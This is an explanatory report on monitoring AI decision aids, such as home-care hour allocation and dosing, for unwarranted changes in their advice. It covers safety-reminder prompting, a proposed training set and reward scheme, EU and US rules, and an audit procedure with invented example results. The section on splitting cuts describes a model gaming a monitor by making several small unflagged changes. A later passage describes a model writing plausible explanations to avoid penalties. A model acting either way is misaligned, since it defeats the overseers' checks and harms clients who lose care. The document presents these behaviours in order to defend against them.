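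The study has no record of when a referral was the right choice, so some of the lost diagnoses may have been sensible referrals. The result still gives an agency reason to test escalation before relying on it. Adding a "send to a reviewer" button to Ruth's software could remove many sound recommendations and few bad ones.

### Safety reminders

Instructions in the prompt require far fewer resources than training. A team led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested such instructions in a study that *Communications Medicine* published in September 2026 (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The researchers asked 20 open-weight models to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 prepared cases, 100 of them derived from real hospital records. Some prompts included an unsafe instruction. The researchers then added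 brief reminders to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety.

Potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. That is a good result for a few lines of text, but about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. Responses also varied when the researchers repeated a case ten times under the same conditions. All ten fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups, but in some of the others the model switched between safe and harmful answers. An agency therefore learns little from trying a reminder once and getting a safe answer.

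The study concerned obedience to bad instructions and, by its own account, does not estimate the risk in working hospitals. Ruth's case manager gives no bad instruction. Her software has a blank page and does not treat it as unsafe, so a general reminder to be careful might not help. A more specific one might: "If this recommendation differs from the last one by more than 5.5 hours, name the entry that changed, or send the case to a reviewer." Nobody appears to have tested such a reminder.

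### A training set for departure flags

A developer could also train a model specifically to handle departures. No training set for this appears to have been published, so this is a proposal.

The set would consist of matched histories that begin with the same record, such as four recommendations of 40 hours, followed by a new file that points to 10. In one version the drop is warranted because a case manager has confirmed that Ruth's daughter now provides care every evening, and in another it is unwarranted because someone skipped a page. The set needs both versions because if every history with a large drop contained a fault, the model could get a perfect score by flagging large drops without reading the file.

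Some cases should be undecidable. The developer can create these by including the same file twice, labelled once as a client's recovery and once as an assessor's mistake. No model can tell the two apart, so the best it can do is send both to a person.

The rewards might look like this:

| | Release without a flag | Release with a flag | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is warranted | 0 | −1 | −2 |
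| Change is unwarranted | −4 | +2 | +5 |

If the chance of a fault is *p*, the expected rewards are −4*p* for releasing the recommendation, 3*p* − 1 for flagging it and 7*p* − 2 for escalating it. The best choice is to release it when *p* is below 14%, flag it between 14% and 25%, and escalate it above 25%. The aid therefore releases an explained departure, which had a 1% chance of a fault in the earlier example. It sends an unexplained one, at 47%, and an undecidable pair, at 50%, to a reviewer. A hospital aid would need different numbers, because escalating an urgent warning can do far more harm than a 2-point penalty reflects.

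The mix of training cases matters as much as the rewards. Suppose half of the large departures in training are faults, but only 9% of those in real use are. A file that fits a fault and a real change equally well then has a 50% chance of being faulty in training and a 9% chance in practice. The model would still apply the training rate and escalate that file when it should let it through. The developer should adjust the model's probabilities using a sample of real cases before the agency uses the model.

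The training set also needs cases where the advice should change but doesn't, such as a client whose hours stay at 20 after a stroke. Without these, the model would learn that keeping the old advice is always safe. For the same reason, some histories should begin with four wrong recommendations and end with the first right one.

Finally, the developer has to check the reasons the model gives. If an explanation protects a recommendation from a penalty, the model can learn to write plausible explanations. The marking should credit a reason only if it names a real change in the file and the recommendation goes back to 40 hours when the developer reverses that change.

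### Splitting one large cut into small ones

Any penalty for large departures creates an incentive to make small ones. Suppose a monitor flags every change of more than 5.5 hours and the developer takes points from the model for each flag. Recommending 10 hours for Ruth now loses points, but recommending 35 doesn't. Five more such steps take her to 10 without a flag, as in the gradual slide described earlier.

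A model can split a cut this way without planning to. If training scores each recommendation separately, recommending 35 instead of 10 scores better each time. No published study appears to have documented a decision aid doing this, but the penalty that Jia and colleagues used for vasopressor doses would allow it, because it applies only to the size of a single step.

The remedy is to score the whole history. The developer measures the largest distance between the recommendations and the last level that a person confirmed, and takes points for any unflagged distance beyond the limit:

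| | One large cut | Six cuts of 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single step | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| Penalty on each step beyond 5.5 hours | 24.5 | 0 |
| Largest distance from the confirmed 40 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Penalty on that distance beyond 5.5 hours | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Splitting the cut now gains the model nothing.

This depends on what counts as confirmation. If the case manager's routine signature on 35 hours resets the baseline, each small cut is measured from a new level, and the cuts can again add up to a large one without being flagged. The signature should reset the baseline only if the screen showed the total change since the last full review. Planned tapers need an exception. A doctor who approves a year of gradual dose reductions has already approved the large total change, so the monitor should compare later doses with that plan.

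The test suggested earlier for copied advice can also reveal shading if it is run on Ruth's March file, with and without her past recommendations. If the model recommends 10 hours without the history and 35 with it, a reviewer should see the 10-hour recommendation. A simpler precaution is to leave flags out of the model's reward and have separate software raise them.

### What developers tell their models to do

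Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. An agency that builds on these models inherits that behaviour unless it adds its own instructions.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution lists reversibility among the factors that determine how serious a harm is. Claude should also express calibrated uncertainty, admit its mistakes and point out when a course of action seems wrong, while leaving the final decision to the people it works for. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline.

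The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to limit the side effects of their actions and keep users informed of them, taking particular care where a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm. It ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also says models should mention uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does.

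Neither document has a rule on departures from past advice. The closest is Anthropic's general expectation that Claude will volunteer information the user would want, which could reasonably include "I recommended 40 hours in December". But a model can mention the December recommendation only if the software supplies it. The rules on uncertainty aren't enough, because a model that misreads a blank page may not be uncertain about its reading. The rules on irreversible actions apply most clearly to software that acts on its own, but Ruth's aid only produces a number for the agency to act on.

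A developer who wants departure flags therefore has to ask for them in the prompt or build them into separate software.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, so a European version of Ruth's programme would probably qualify. Safety components in the electricity supply are on the same list, and many AI-based medical devices qualify under the rules for products.

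Most of these duties are not yet in force because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone systems, which include those for critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review, now have until 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay is meant to give companies time to use technical standards that committees are still writing.

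| Duty for high-risk systems | What the Act requires | What it would do for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and its provider and user keep the logs for at least six months | Preserves evidence, but six months covers only two or three quarterly assessments |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it | Lets the case manager reject the 10, but doesn't show her the 40 |
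| Model changes (Article 43) | A substantial modification needs a new assessment of conformity | May catch a major update, but not a skipped page |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | The provider reports a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a major disruption of infrastructure | Applies after serious harm |
| Explanations (Article 86) | A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask what role the system played | Helps after the decision, if she asks |

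None of these articles requires a flag on an individual recommendation. A provider might add one to meet the duty on human oversight, since a case manager can hardly judge the 10 without the earlier figures. But the Act does not specify how to meet that duty, and a provider could argue that training staff and giving them an override button is enough.

The minimum retention period is also too short for the comparisons a monitor needs. An agency that assesses clients every three months and wants a year's baseline has to keep records longer than that, and longer still to investigate a fault like the one that stopped the amiodarone reminder for three years.

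### Legal duties in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision software only if it counts as a medical device. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software falls outside that definition. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

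To meet that condition, the guidance recommends that software show relevant facts about the patient and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a departure flag. A notice about the blank form entry would probably have saved Ruth's case manager from the error. But the recommendation concerns inputs, so it would not cover a sharp change in advice caused by an update when the patient's data stayed the same. FDA guidance is also not binding.

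For AI that does count as a device, the FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Regulators can therefore ask, before an update, how many recommendations it will reverse. However, the FDA can be satisfied by a plan that shows good overall accuracy, even if a doctor would not know when the device contradicts its advice from a month earlier. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, generally within 30 days.

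The FDA would not normally regulate software that allocates home care, because it distributes a public service and does not diagnose or treat anyone. The Medicaid rules on notices and hearings matter more for Ruth. They require an individual notice with reasons, but it goes to the client after the agency has decided to make the cut. The grid standards on failed alarm processors don't require a flag on individual advice either.

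Where no law covers a missed departure, responsibility for it is open to argument. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each to be responsible for their own part. It argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the system is outside their control. This applies to a doctor who never sees last month's advice because the organisation that chose the software didn't display it, though it could have.

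### An audit in six steps

An agency that has kept its logs can do most of the following audit itself, and it should repeat the audit after every update to the model, the prompt or the assessment form.

1. **Set the limits.** Before seeing any results, the agency decides how many missed faults, false alarms and delays it will accept. Otherwise it can be tempted to approve whatever the new version achieves.

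2. **Replay logged cases.** Auditors run a sample of past files through the old and new versions and list every recommendation that changed. They should replay full histories as well as single files, because a split cut is invisible in any one assessment. A language model needs about ten runs per file. If a file produces a harmful recommendation in 3 runs out of 10, a single replay misses it 70% of the time, but ten replays miss it only about 3% of the time.

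3. **Inject faults.** In copies of sound files, auditors blank out a page, swap in another client's assessment, change a unit, freeze the data at an earlier date or replace a drug code. They know the right answer because they created the fault. Some faults should come with a false but plausible explanation, as a neighbour's complete assessment would.

4. **Include real emergencies.** The test set needs cases in which a sudden and extreme change was right, such as stopping a drug that was poisoning a patient. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who considers language models "least safe at the clinical extremes". A test set made up of ordinary cases and injected faults would reward a monitor that blocks everything unusual.

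5. **Measure the errors and the delay.** Auditors count the faults that passed without a flag, the flags on sound recommendations, and the emergencies that the system held up. They record the longest delays as well as the typical one, since one patient who waits a day may suffer more than 20 who wait ten minutes.

6. **Follow each escalation to its end.** For a sample of cases, auditors find out who received the escalation, when that person opened it, and whether they could change the outcome before it took effect. A log entry that reads "sent to reviewer" is not enough. In Ohio the automatic pages reached computer staff who didn't tell the operators, and Idaho's hearing officers could not change a budget.

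Here are invented results for an update to a hospital's dosing aid. The auditors used 700 ordinary cases, 200 injected faults and 100 real emergencies, and followed 50 escalations for each version.

| Measure | Limit | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults missed | 15% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| False alarms on ordinary cases | 3% | 14 of 700 (2%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |
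| Emergencies held up | 2% | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Longest delay to an emergency | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Escalations that reached someone able to act in time | 90% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The hospital should not install the new version, because it delays nine emergencies instead of two, and one of those patients waits three hours. It does meet the limits for missed faults and false alarms, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that it misses fewer faults.

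The test also contains far more faults than a real ward would. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is faulty, 100,000 recommendations contain 100 faults. The new version would catch 89 of them and the old one 85, but the new version would also raise about 1,000 more false alarms, or 250 for each additional fault caught. At ten minutes a review, staff would need about 42 hours to catch each additional fault.

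The extra alarms may also explain the last row, since reviewers are less likely to open a case in time when the queue is longer. If every flag leads to an escalation and reviewers always judge correctly, the old version stops 78% of faults before they do harm (85% × 92%), while the new one stops 55% (89% × 62%). The hospital could hire more reviewers, flag fewer sound recommendations or keep the old version, and should then rerun the audit.
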